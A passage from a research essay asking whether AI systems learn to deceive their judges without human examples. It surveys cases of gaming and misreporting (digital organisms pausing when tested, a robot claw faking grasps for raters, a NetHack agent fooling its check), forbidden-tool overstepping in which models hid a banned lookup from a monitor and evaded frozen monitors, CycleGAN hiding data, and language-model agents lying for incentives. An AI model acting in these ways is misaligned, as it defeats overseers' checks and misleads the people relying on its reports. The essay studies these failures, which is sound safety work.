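A system that works alone may gain by misleading the person or automatic test that judges its work, much as the negotiating agents could gain by misleading the other side. Such cases are more directly relevant than a poker bluff to whether AI systems would be honest with their overseers, because the task included no opponent.

### Programs that stopped copying when tested

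Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for processing time and storage. Nobody has to score them, because a program that copies itself faster leaves more descendants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when Charles Ofria tried to stop such programs from evolving to copy themselves faster.

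Ofria wanted to know how organisms evolve to withstand a high rate of mutation. His organisms could also copy themselves faster by performing tasks that let them run their code faster, which would have confused the results. He therefore set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system removed any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population.

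Copying rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had given the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the normal environment. Lehman and colleagues don't trace the mutations involved, but the behavior could easily have evolved in two steps. A mutation that stops copying only on the test inputs does a program little harm, because it seldom receives those inputs anywhere else. If a later mutation makes its descendants copy faster, the test doesn't detect the change.

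Ofria then changed the test so that its inputs varied at random, as they did in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, at random. For example, a program could perform a task only when one of its inputs was odd. A mutant that performed the task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the mutants that passed then copied faster than their parents.

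The method that finally worked tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied faster than its ancestors.

Stopping on the test inputs was a false signal, because a program that copied slowly in the test would normally copy slowly elsewhere too, and these organisms did not. The random strategy is a less clear case, because the organisms behaved the same way in both environments and some just happened to be copying slowly when tested. It still fits the definition of deception used here, since without the test, selection would have favoured performing the task every time. Making the test resemble normal conditions defeats a program that reacts to the test, but not one that acts at random. Repeating the test would catch most of the random ones, since a program that performs a task half the time would pass ten tests in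 a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

The normal environment favoured fast copying, but the test removed any increase in speed that it could measure, so only hidden increases could survive, even though nothing in the experiment rewarded hiding itself. Overseers might create the same pressure if they removed every AI system that showed a certain ability while the rest of its training rewarded it.

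### The claw in front of the camera

People can often recognise good work without being able to write a formula that rewards it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by learning the reward from people's choices. A person watches two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell". A neural network called the reward model then learns to predict these choices. Leaving aside a small allowance for human error, it assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability

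*e*^(*R*₁) / (*e*^(*R*₁) + *e*^(*R*₂)),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible, while people keep judging new clips. The agent starts by acting at random and has no human movements to copy. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour.

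OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The accompanying paper does not include this example.

The formula shows how this could happen. If people prefer a clip of an apparent grasp to one of an empty claw nine times out of ten, the reward model will score the apparent grasp about 2.2 higher, since *e*^2.2 is about 9. If people can't tell a real grasp from a claw held in front of the object, they will choose each half the time, and the model will give both the same reward. The illusion only requires the claw to be in the right position, while a real grasp also requires it to close around the object and hold it, so trial and error will probably find the illusion first.

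Asking people for more judgments of the same kind would not have helped. People who saw the misplaced claw thought it was doing well, so each new judgment reinforced the mistake. Christiano and colleagues did find that fresh judgments can correct a reward model that has captured only part of the goal. In one test with the video game Pong, a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points stood in for the human judges. When it compared only clips from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Judgments of later clips could have corrected this.

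The raters may also have been doing what they were asked to do. Their instructions for the robot tasks in the paper included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They took three to five seconds to answer on average. The instruction sensibly stops people from guessing about things they haven't seen, but it also means that a convincing appearance of success gets full credit.

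OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth and see when the claw was in front of the object rather than around it. Once raters prefer clips of real grasps, the reward model scores the illusion lower and training moves the robot away from it.

Adding the lines also served as a rough control. It changed what the raters could see, and the illusion stopped working, which suggests that the robot had kept its claw there because of the effect on them. But OpenAI gives no figures from before and after the change, and doesn't mention how many training runs produced the trick or whether the robot later grasped objects reliably.

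### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN learns to turn one kind of image into another without matched pairs of examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). One network, *F*, turned photographs into maps, and another, *G*, turned maps into photographs.

The training made two demands on them. The images had to look real to other networks, called discriminators, which were learning to tell real images from generated ones. A photograph turned into a map and back also had to come out unchanged, and so did a map turned into a photograph and back. The penalty for failing this second demand was

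‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖ + ‖*F*(*G*(*y*)) − *y*‖,

where *x* is a photograph, *y* is a map, and the bars measure the difference between two images.

The method's designers hoped that this penalty would make the map represent the photograph's contents in a meaningful way. A plain map leaves out most of the detail. Many photographs, with different roof colours or with trees in different places, correspond to the same map, so nobody could recover the right one from the map alone. Yet the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although the map had shown that area as solid grey.

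The network had stored the missing detail in tiny variations of shade. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, they saw a fine pattern in the generated map that was absent from a real one. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, spoiled the recovered photograph. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, had the same effect. Smoother noise, which varied over larger patches, did little harm.

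Even a small image has plenty of room for such a code. A 256 by 256 pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 196,608 values. Shifting each one up or down by a single level could store about 25 kilobytes.

The hidden pattern is better described as concealment, although Chu and colleagues write that the model learned to "cheat". The pattern kept information from anyone looking at the map without suggesting anything false. The score was also accurate, since the second network could recover the photograph. The training did reward one kind of false impression, because *F* scored better when a discriminator classified its maps as real. But the designers built in that reward deliberately, so it provides little evidence about whether deception arises without being rewarded directly.

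CycleGAN also depended on human data, because it learned what maps look like from maps that people had made. But those maps contained no hidden photographs, so they gave the network no examples of deception to copy. The network probably hid the detail because it had to meet both demands at once. The map had to contain the detail for the photograph to be recoverable, and the detail had to be faint for the map to look real.

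Chu and colleagues suggest a change that could test this explanation: giving the map an extra channel, beyond its three colours, where the network could store the detail openly. If the discriminator did not examine that channel and the pattern disappeared from the visible colours, the network had probably been hiding the detail only because it had nowhere else to put it.

### What the judge can see

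A judge can reward only what it observes. If an honest behaviour and a deceptive one look the same to the judge, they earn the same reward, so training on that reward alone will not favour the honest one. Other factors then decide which behaviour survives. Digital organisms that hid their speed during the test left more descendants outside it. The claw's illusion of grasping was probably easier to learn than a real grasp. In CycleGAN, an ordinary map could not have carried enough detail to recover the photograph.

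A very brief observation can have the same result. In an experiment recounted by Dharna and colleagues, Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to look for an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The test sampled its output for only two thousandths of a second, during which the signal seemed steady, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly.

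An agent trained by Martin Klissarov and colleagues passed a test in the dungeon game NetHack without doing the task, which was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The test checked only whether the Oracle's image was next to the agent. The agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations. While a character is hallucinating, every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random, and eventually one of those next to the agent often looked like the Oracle. The test recorded a success in 40% of attempts, far more than for earlier methods. The agent learned this behavior through reinforcement learning, although its reward drew on a language model's judgments about what counts as progress.

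Other systems earn high scores without giving anyone a false impression. In a boat-racing game that Dharna and colleagues also describe, an agent drove in circles around a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing. It scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. Its points correctly counted the targets it hit, and anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing. Lehman and colleagues describe virtual creatures that were supposed to walk but evolved to be tall and fall over, and their scores correctly measured their speed. Researchers usually group such cases with the claw as "reward hacking", although the boat's designers had rewarded the wrong thing, while the claw's raters rewarded the right thing but were mistaken about whether it had happened.

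### Whether an accident of selection can deceive

One objection is that "deceive" is too strong a word for the claw. The robot did not know that anyone was watching. It moved at random, and training made a position that earned more reward more common. The test that judged the digital organisms only compared two numbers, so it had no beliefs that could be false. On this view, the people who used a single camera or gave every organism the same inputs are entirely at fault.

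But the robot misleads the raters just as it would if it had meant to deceive them. They think it has grasped the object and approve, which makes the behaviour more likely. Someone who relied on their approval could put the robot to work and find that it can't pick anything up. The claw may have first moved in front of the object by chance, but training kept it there because people misjudged what they saw.

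Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which an evolved program misled its test by accident. The experiment used GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them. The test compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then wrongly gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its rivals. Because the deletion gave that candidate no advantage over the others, selection would not have favoured deleting files.

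The objection is more convincing as a point about predicting what a system will do next. Nothing suggests that the claw would have blocked a second camera without further training, and the organisms that stopped copying on one set of inputs had no general ability to detect tests. A program can stop when it receives certain numbers without understanding what they are for, although Dharna and colleagues write of the organisms' "understanding of the test". On the scale that Smith and colleagues adapted from animal research, the organisms are close to the stick insect because they inherited their trick, while the claw is closer to the dog that has learned to whine at the door.

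Such systems may still be hard to oversee. After Ofria corrected the inputs, the population evolved a new trick, though no single organism worked it out. A population that keeps evolving can defeat a series of tests even if no member could defeat more than one.

### What case reports can show

The digital organisms and the claw are well documented, and either case is enough to show that systems can learn to mislead their judges without any human examples of deception. The two cases don't show how often this happens, because neither account reports how many similar systems behaved honestly.

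Collections of such cases don't show how often they happen either. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. They made the contributors co-authors, so Ofria's story is first-hand. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave hacking a reward function as an example. Their request excluded ordinary successes, such as a robot that had simply learned to grasp objects.

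The number of anecdotes about each kind of system can't show whether training from scratch leads to more deception than imitation does, because it also depends on how often researchers use each method. Suppose one method produces a system that misleads its judge in 1 run out of 100, and another does so in 1 run out of 10,000. If researchers use the second method a hundred times as often, both will produce the same number of anecdotes.

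The collections also miss cases. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers often treat such results as obstacles, fix the bug and move on. Surprise also depends on expectations, so a trick that seemed remarkable twenty years ago might now seem too ordinary to report. People can report only the tricks they notice. Ofria noticed his because copying rates rose when they should have stayed flat. A system that fooled its judge without leaving such a trace would go unreported. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the collections suggest.

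Dharna and colleagues mostly left out experiments that researchers had set up to see whether a model would manipulate or coerce people, because they wanted behaviour that had turned up during other work. Their 26 cases are more convincing in one respect, since few of the researchers had designed a situation to bring the behaviour out. But the cases rarely come with a control, so readers depend on the researchers' own diagnosis.

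Jakob Foerster described agents that were learning to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Their rewards were rising, so his team thought training was going well, but the agents had learned to leave the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's own AI, which was fairly good, then took over their units and fought for them. In another case, a program that was supposed to give two learning robots equally fair challenges seemed to make the task harder for one and easier for the other. The researchers never fully worked out how it told the robots apart.

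Dharna and colleagues count 16 of their anecdotes as new, though researchers had already published the basic facts of some, including CycleGAN. Several of the new ones involve language models, so they don't show that deception can arise without human examples. In one, a language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began claiming in comments that its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the second repeated those claims in its labels. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the second model, which, as with the claw, changed what the judge could see.

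Retellings can also change details. Dharna and colleagues at one point describe the claw's human judge as watching in real time, whereas OpenAI describes people comparing pairs of clips. Dharna and colleagues also leave the organisms' random strategy out of Ofria's story. This omission matters more because a reader could conclude that a test only needs to resemble normal conditions. Ofria had already tried making the test resemble normal conditions, and it was not enough.

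Researchers could measure the missing rate for digital organisms fairly easily. Discover (2005) describes Avida, a program that evolves these organisms and automatically records every mutation in each one. With a system like this, researchers could repeat Ofria's experiment a hundred times, count the populations that evolved to stop copying themselves when tested, and see which mutations came first. A similar study of the claw could train many robots, some with one camera and some with two, and count how many in each group learned to fake a grasp.

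## What reward and competition add to models that began by imitating people

Studies of language models can show whether reward or competition makes deception more common, because researchers can count how often the same model deceives with and without them. These studies cannot show that deception arises without human examples. Some change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, while others change only the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts.

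Few of the starting models were trained only to imitate people, because developers usually follow imitation with training that rewards helpful answers. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested models from before and after that stage. The other studies described here start with models that have already completed it, so they measure what further reward or competition adds.

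### Rewarding the answer and ignoring the method

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the weights of three small models on three tasks. In a question-answering task, the model searches the web and must cite its sources. Its tool list includes an "Insider Lookup", which returns the correct answer, and a warning that only internal staff may use it. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A shopping task also includes two forbidden tools, and its reward depends only on which product the model buys.

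In the role-play task, the prompt gives the model a private log of something it has supposedly done, such as deliberately leaving backdoors in a customer's code. In that example, the customer then asks why their website was hacked. A separate model scores the reply for helpfulness and safety, and this score is the reward. To measure deception, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the replies. It agreed with human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples.

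Each cell in the table gives the figure before training, after training for the task reward, and after training with an added monitor.

| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model used the forbidden lookup | 0.2% → 99.7% → 0.0% | 0.9% → 99.9% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 100.0% → 0.0% |
| Questions on which it used the lookup and hid this | 0.1% → 14.6% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 7.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 5.2% → 0.0% |
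| Forbidden calls per shopping task | 5.17 → 1.02 → 0.00 | 1.52 → 1.05 → 0.00 | 1.38 → 1.16 → 0.00 |
| Deception rate in role-play | 88.3% → 93.4% → 6.3% | 80.9% → 76.7% → 9.4% | 69.0% → 30.9% → 7.2% |

Training for task success drove only the use of the forbidden lookup to nearly 100%, although Li and colleagues write that it did so for deception in all three tasks. In role-play, the models already deceived often before training, and the rate then rose slightly for Gemma and fell for both Qwen models. The scoring model in that task received the whole interaction, including the private log, so missing information cannot explain why it rewarded dishonest replies. The researchers suggest that it could not always distinguish a truthful answer from a subtle evasion.

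Using the lookup broke a rule, but it did not mislead the checker, because the answers were right. The model also usually disclosed the lookup when it cited its sources. Presenting the answer as the result of an ordinary search is a clearer case of deception, and became more common after training. However, a model that hardly ever used the lookup had few chances to hide it. Hiding it also did not increase the reward, which ignored citations, so it may have been a by-product of a habit of citing web pages.

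The researchers then changed what the evaluation covered. A monitor, which is another language model, reads the whole interaction and quotes any behaviour it considers dishonest, along with the evidence. A third model checks the accusation. The trained model's score becomes

*r* − λ*v*,

where *r* is the task reward, *v* is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the accusation holds up, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If *r* is at most 1 and λ is greater than 1, a fully proven deception costs more than the task can earn. The monitor keeps training too, so it can learn to recognise new evasions. Under this arrangement the models stopped using the forbidden tools and also got better at the task itself. They answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the lookup, compared with 16% to 33% before any training.

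The same monitor was much less effective when it was frozen, meaning that it did not keep learning. Qwen3-4B still used the lookup on 97% of questions and hid about half of those uses, compared with 7% when there was no monitor. The hidden share rose from 15% to 53% for Gemma and from 5% to 8% for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues explain that the model tries many wordings and training reinforces any that escape the penalty. Similarly, Ofria's digital organisms evolved to hide their speed only because his test removed the fast ones. However, Gemma hid almost none of its lookups with a simpler frozen monitor that only gave a verdict.

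### Rewarding what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded persuasion instead of correct answers. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two messages per item, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on the messages the majority preferred. GPT-4o compared new messages with the source material to find false claims.

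After this training, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of Qwen's sales pitches, and disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.0% of its campaign messages and from 1.7% to 4.0% of its posts. Llama's rates also rose in sales and campaigning, but disinformation in its posts fell from 7.8% to 6.6%. A second method, which also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, raised disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, a 188.6% increase and the paper's most striking figure.

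The sales results cast doubt on the idea that false claims spread because they worked. Qwen's misrepresentations rose by more than half, yet its pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.1% of the time. Llama's pitches won 56.3% of the time, but its rate of misrepresentation hardly changed. Qwen's increase was also small in absolute terms, at about five pitches out of 1,024 (one for each test product).

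A short calculation shows how much the audience's choices could have contributed directly. If a share *p* of messages are false, and a false message beats a true one with probability *w*, then the share of false messages among the winners is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*.

For Qwen's posts, *p* was about 0.017, so even if false posts had always beaten true ones, only about 3.3% of the winners would have been false. After training, 4.0% of the model's posts were false with one method and 4.8% with the other, so the model did more than match the rate of falsehood among the winners. It may have learned a style that the audience liked, such as vivid detail and exact figures, and made more false claims as a result. Training a copy on posts picked at random would show how much of the increase came from the audience's choices.

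### Adding an incentive or a rival without training

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) makes the cleanest comparison with and without an incentive. Eighteen models acted as customer-service agents in areas such as refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model what the customer was entitled to. They counted lies only when it had answered correctly, so a refund denial counted as a lie was unlikely to result from misreading the policy.

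In conversations with no conflicting incentive, the models made false claims in at most 2.1% of cases. The average rose to about 24% when a private note in the prompt gave them a reason to favour the company, and to about 69% when the prompt told them to lie. With only the incentive, the models differed widely, from GPT-5.5, which never lied, to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lied in just over half of cases.

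The weights stayed the same, so the increase came from the prompt. But in the refund cases, the note described an incentive and also included an instruction to avoid paying cash "by any means available to you in the conversation". A model could reasonably read this instruction as permission to lie.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, put six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, into a bidding contest. Two agents compete for a contract, and each has a private profile that lists its true abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o plays both the client, who picks a winner based on the agents' public statements, and an auditor, who compares those statements with the profiles. After a session, the agent reads the record, writes down what it has learned and revises its own instructions. It does this once, and its weights don't change.

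The agents said something false in 84% to 94% of sessions even before this revision and without permission to deceive, so this share had little room to rise. The average share of turns containing a falsehood rose from 48% to 63%, and the average win rate from 6% to 37%.

When the researchers gave unrevised agents permission to deceive, falsehoods appeared in 67% of turns, but the win rate was still only 7%. More lying alone therefore can't explain why the revised agents won. They may have told more convincing lies or learned to address the client's needs.

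Ying and colleagues also had agents revise their instructions with honesty as the goal. Gemini then won every contest, but the auditor found more than five false claims per session from it, compared with fewer than four after ordinary revision. The researchers interpret this count as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, although they define it as the number of deceptive claims. These runs therefore do not show how well a truthful bidder would have done.

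The researchers call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once a population has adopted it. A single revision cannot establish this. It would take many rounds in which honest and deceptive agents competed and the losers could copy the winners.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* also changed only prompts in its competitive game. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-5 mini, built up industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource. When prompts permitted lying, the share of announcements that did not match the agents' next moves rose from 44% to 65%. Most of the increase came from cases where an agent announced one target and attacked another, which doubled from 17% to 34% of announcements. The overall rate of mismatches stayed about the same when agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been.

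The agents were competing in every version, so this experiment measures the effect of permission. A version in which no agent gained by attacking would show how many of the mismatches depended on competition. Asking each agent privately for its real plan when it made an announcement would also distinguish lies from changes of mind.

### A new tactic or a familiar one made more common

When deception rises under reward, the model may have discovered a tactic that was absent from its human training text, or it may have learned to use a human tactic more often. Either can produce the same increase in the rate of deception.

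Reward training for language models often includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, like Diplodocus's penalty for departing from human moves. With this penalty, how common a behaviour becomes depends on how common it was in the starting model and how much reward it receives, wherever the model learned it.

Before training, Gemma used the forbidden lookup on about one question in 500. If each update covered 600 attempts, as in the settings that Li and colleagues list for their main method, about one attempt in the first update would have used it. Reward multiplied the odds of using it by more than 100,000. The model may have learned from human text that people take forbidden shortcuts, or it may have tried the tool simply because it was on the list. Reward would have reinforced the behaviour in either case.

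Rare use of a tactic before reward training is weak evidence that the tactic is new. A tactic that never appears in 1,000 attempts could have a true rate of around 0.3%, which is high enough for it to appear during training and for reward to reinforce it. Frequent use before reward training doesn't prove that the model learned the tactic from people either, because earlier training for helpful answers may have encouraged it.

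When only the prompt changes, the model must already have had what it needed to produce the tactic. But it may have combined familiar ideas into a new plan rather than copied the tactic whole. The bidding agents, for example, wrote new strategies after reading what their rivals had said. They had learned the language for those strategies, and probably a good deal about persuasion, from human text.

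Comparing the kinds of lie a model tells before and after training is more informative than counting its lies. The customer-service researchers did this with Llama-3.1-8B. When they rewarded it for ending conversations in the company's favour, its lying rate barely changed, starting at 51% and ending between 50% and 53% depending on the method. Rewarding the outcome owed to the customer lowered the rate to 40% with one method. Invented policies, pressure and omission were the main kinds of lie throughout.

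This fits the view that reward mostly adjusts habits the model already has, but it is a weak test. Only 10% of the practice conversations had ended in the company's favour, so the model had few successes to learn from. The categories are also so broad that a completely new lie about the refund policy would still count as an invented policy.

The published examples of deceptive replies in Li and colleagues' role-play resemble excuses that people often make, so the model's training data probably contained many like them. One agent, whose log recorded that it had left the backdoors on purpose, apologised for having "inadvertently" introduced them. Another, which had been earning secret commissions, explained that expensive brands were better made.

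A deceptive tactic that works but people avoid, like Libratus's huge bets, would be better evidence of discovery than one people commonly use. An equivalent is harder to find in language because nobody has a complete list of the ways people mislead each other.

Researchers could instead remove one tactic from the training text. They might train one small model on ordinary negotiations and another on the same collection minus those in which a person feigned interest in a worthless item, then give both the same reward for bargaining well. If both models feigned interest, reward would be enough to produce that tactic in a model already trained on human bargaining. The second model's training text would still include pretending in other contexts, however, so the result would not show that the model could have learned to pretend without any examples.

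## Would training without human examples remove deception?

A system trained without human examples can still deceive. It might deceive less than a system that had learned to imitate people. Alternatively, the source of the data might matter less than what a system gains by deceiving and how well anyone can check its work. It is hard to tell which of these two claims is right, because human data contains both lies and habits of honesty.

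### The strong claim

Training without human examples does not always remove deception, since several systems have developed it without them. Pluribus learned poker only by playing copies of itself, yet it bluffed professionals into folding winning hands. A selfish agent sent its teammates false reports, a simulated trader faked demand for its shares, and Charles Ofria's digital organisms stopped copying themselves when tested. The smallest case, Sahbane and colleagues' war game, is also the best controlled. Its signaller learned to feign strength only when doing so could influence its opponent.

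People wrote the rules and rewards in all these cases, as they will for any AI system. A defender of the strong claim could count the rules and rewards as human examples, but then no system could ever test the claim.

A better defence is to limit the claim to deception that a system plans because of what its overseers will believe. Even Pluribus, which tracked what a well-informed opponent should think about its cards, had no information about its developers. These systems therefore don't test the narrower claim.

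### How two surveys explain deception

According to Park and colleagues, a model can learn to deceive from training data that contains many examples of deception, or from training that systematically rewards it. Removing human examples would affect only the data. Park and colleagues find that reinforcement learning tends to produce deception in competitive games, and they suggest that researchers choose collaborative games instead.

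Chen and colleagues arrange the causes of deception in three levels. The lowest is imitated data, which includes propaganda and manipulative advertising in internet text, as well as examples that attackers plant on purpose. The next is flawed rewards, which encourage something other than what the developers wanted. The highest is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fitted its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. They compare a student who copies homework for a good grade with one who has come to want top marks for their own sake and so cheats in the final exam. Training without human examples would remove only the lowest level. Chen and colleagues treat deception that researchers reward on purpose separately.

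They also write that deception occurs only when a system has an incentive, the necessary abilities and a trigger, such as a gap in supervision. The abilities they list include planning and understanding the world. This account fits language models better than it fits the robot that held its claw in front of the camera. The robot couldn't plan to fool its raters, but a reward and a blind spot in the raters' view were enough to produce behaviour that was deceptive by a definition based on effect, which Chen and colleagues also use.

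The surveys differ over why chatbots tend to agree with their users, a tendency called sycophancy. Park and colleagues report that larger models were more sycophantic, but that more reinforcement learning did not increase sycophancy in one study. They suggest it may be a sophisticated kind of imitation. Chen and colleagues trace it to both data and flawed rewards. Either explanation could be right, since people flatter each other and raters like being agreed with, and a list of cases can't show how much each cause contributes.

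### What human data supplies

The best argument for the weaker claim is that human data provides ready-made lies. Park and colleagues describe a game of Diplomacy in which Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. In another case, evaluators asked the language model GPT-4 to hire someone to solve an "I'm not a robot" test. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The evaluators had given it hints when it got stuck, but had not suggested lying.

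A system that had never encountered human language would be very unlikely to invent either excuse. If it chose words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, it would produce a particular ten-word sentence once in 10³⁰ attempts on average. Even a system that had learned the language would need to know that people have girlfriends and poor eyesight, and that others accept these as explanations.

This argument is weaker for simple actions. The simulated trader, which had six actions to choose from, found a profitable way to deceive without any examples. Agents with secret roles needed a more elaborate disguise, and most did not learn to pretend. Recordings of people playing those roles might have helped them.

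Human data also contains norms of honesty. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) that language models get most of their abilities from imitating people, and that they are not ruthless by default because most people aren't. A system trained from scratch has no human behaviour to imitate, so if a lie and a true statement earn the same reward, nothing in its training favours the truth.

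These influences can work against each other. Under the penalty that kept Diplodocus close to human play, reward multiplies the odds of a behaviour by *e*^(*g*/λ), where *g* is the extra reward the behaviour earns and a smaller λ lets the system depart further from its starting model. Suppose a lie earns 0.1 more than the truth and λ is 0.02. The odds of lying then rise by a factor of about 148, so a model that initially lied once in 1,000 attempts would end up lying about 13% of the time. If norms of honesty had made the lie a hundred times rarer at the start, the final rate would be only about 0.15%. But at a λ of 0.005 the factor is about 485 million, and both models would lie almost every time.

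Human data should therefore matter most when training keeps a system close to its starting point or stops before the system has explored much. Whether the data increases or reduces a kind of deception depends on how often people deceive in that way. People often make excuses for being late, so imitating them probably makes that kind of lie more common, while imitating human poker players would have made Libratus's enormous bluffs rarer.

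Park and colleagues report one comparison that seems to count against the weaker claim. In a set of text adventure games called MACHIAVELLI, reinforcement-learning agents without ethical constraints achieved their goals and behaved unethically more often than the other agents. However, the agents chose from actions that people had written, so they did not have to invent a lie. Unethical behaviour also includes much besides deception.

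A fair test of the weaker claim also has to compare equally capable systems. More capable systems may deceive more because they are better at it, wherever they learned it. In a test that Park and colleagues describe, a burglar asks the model which room contains the more expensive item. GPT-4 recommended the wrong room 98% of the time, and less advanced models were worse at this.

### A comparison that changes only the human data

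The closest existing comparisons don't show whether training without human examples would remove deception. The experiments with the Diplomacy agents DORA and DNVI did not measure deception, and the bargaining agents trained with human conversations played different games from those trained without them.

According to Wiblin, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, plans to train small models of the same size on the same data, some in the ordinary way and others with an objective meant to make them honest. Both groups would learn from human data, so the comparison could help show whether changing the objective reduces deception, but not whether removing human examples would.

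To isolate the effect of human data, researchers could use a bargaining game in which players make binding offers and can also press one of a few buttons to say what they value. They would record several thousand games between people, set up four groups of agents with the starting points in the table, and then train all four by reinforcement learning with the same reward.

| Starting point | What it would help to show |
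|---|---|
| Random settings | How much deception arises without examples |
| Imitation of all the human games | The combined effect of human lies and human honesty |
| Imitation of the human games that contain no false signals | Whether examples of lying make the difference |
| Imitation of games between programs trained from scratch, with false signals as common as in the human games | Whether any head start has the same effect as a human one |

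Researchers would have to match the groups by ability, but not by their scores in the game itself, because if lying raises scores, an honest agent with the same score as a liar must be better at something else. Researchers could instead match the agents by their scores in a version of the game with the buttons switched off.

The researchers would then count the signals that both made a partner's estimate of the sender's values less accurate and earned the sender a better deal. Some agents might develop private meanings for the buttons, so the researchers would first have to work out what each signal usually meant within its group. They would also train more agents whose partners could not see the buttons, to show which signals persisted because of their effect on partners.

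The number of runs matters because agents trained in the same way can learn very different strategies. If half the runs in one group and a fifth of those in another produced agents that lied regularly, researchers would need about 40 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Training that many agents is practical for a small game but hardly so for a frontier model.

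If the weaker claim is right, agents that started from random settings should lie less than equally capable agents that started from all the human games. The same experiment could test the rival claim by varying how far the players' interests conflict and how often an inspector checks their signals. The results would apply to agents that signal with buttons rather than sentences. An agent has to learn a human language from people in some form, so no similar experiment could compare fluent liars with and without human examples.

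### Payoffs and oversight

The evidence for the rival claim comes from experiments that changed the payoffs but not the training method. Selfish bargaining agents sent almost meaningless messages, while agents with a shared reward sent informative ones. Robots that competed with strangers evolved to hide the location of food, while clones signalled it. Changing what the judge could see also removed the deception in the case of the claw.

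A simple calculation shows why oversight matters. Suppose a lie gains *g* if nobody notices and costs *L* if someone does. It pays on average when the chance of being caught is below

*g*/(*g* + *L*).

If a successful lie gains 1 point and a detected one loses 9, lying raises the expected score whenever the inspector catches fewer than one lie in ten. This threshold is the same wherever the system learned to lie. A system can lower the inspector's success rate by learning to lie more subtly, so penalising detected lies rewards better concealment as well as honesty.

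But incentives alone don't determine what a system learns. The red soldiers without a bonus stayed honest, although they probably had something to gain by pretending. The language models that worked as customer-service agents had similar incentives but differed widely in how often they lied for the company. All of them had learned from human text, so human examples don't explain the difference, but their later training probably does.

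The rival claim, that payoffs matter more than data, is also unclear and can only be tested for a particular range of rewards and level of supervision. An experimenter could make the reward for lying so large that nothing else mattered, or so small that any difference in the data would matter more. A more defensible version is that payoffs and oversight largely determine whether a deceptive behaviour survives training, while human data affects whether the system finds it and what form it takes.

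### From opponents to overseers

Self-play could reliably produce bluffing in games without making AI systems mislead their developers. One objection to generalizing from bluffing in games to misleading developers is that the rules of games such as poker reward players for misleading each other.

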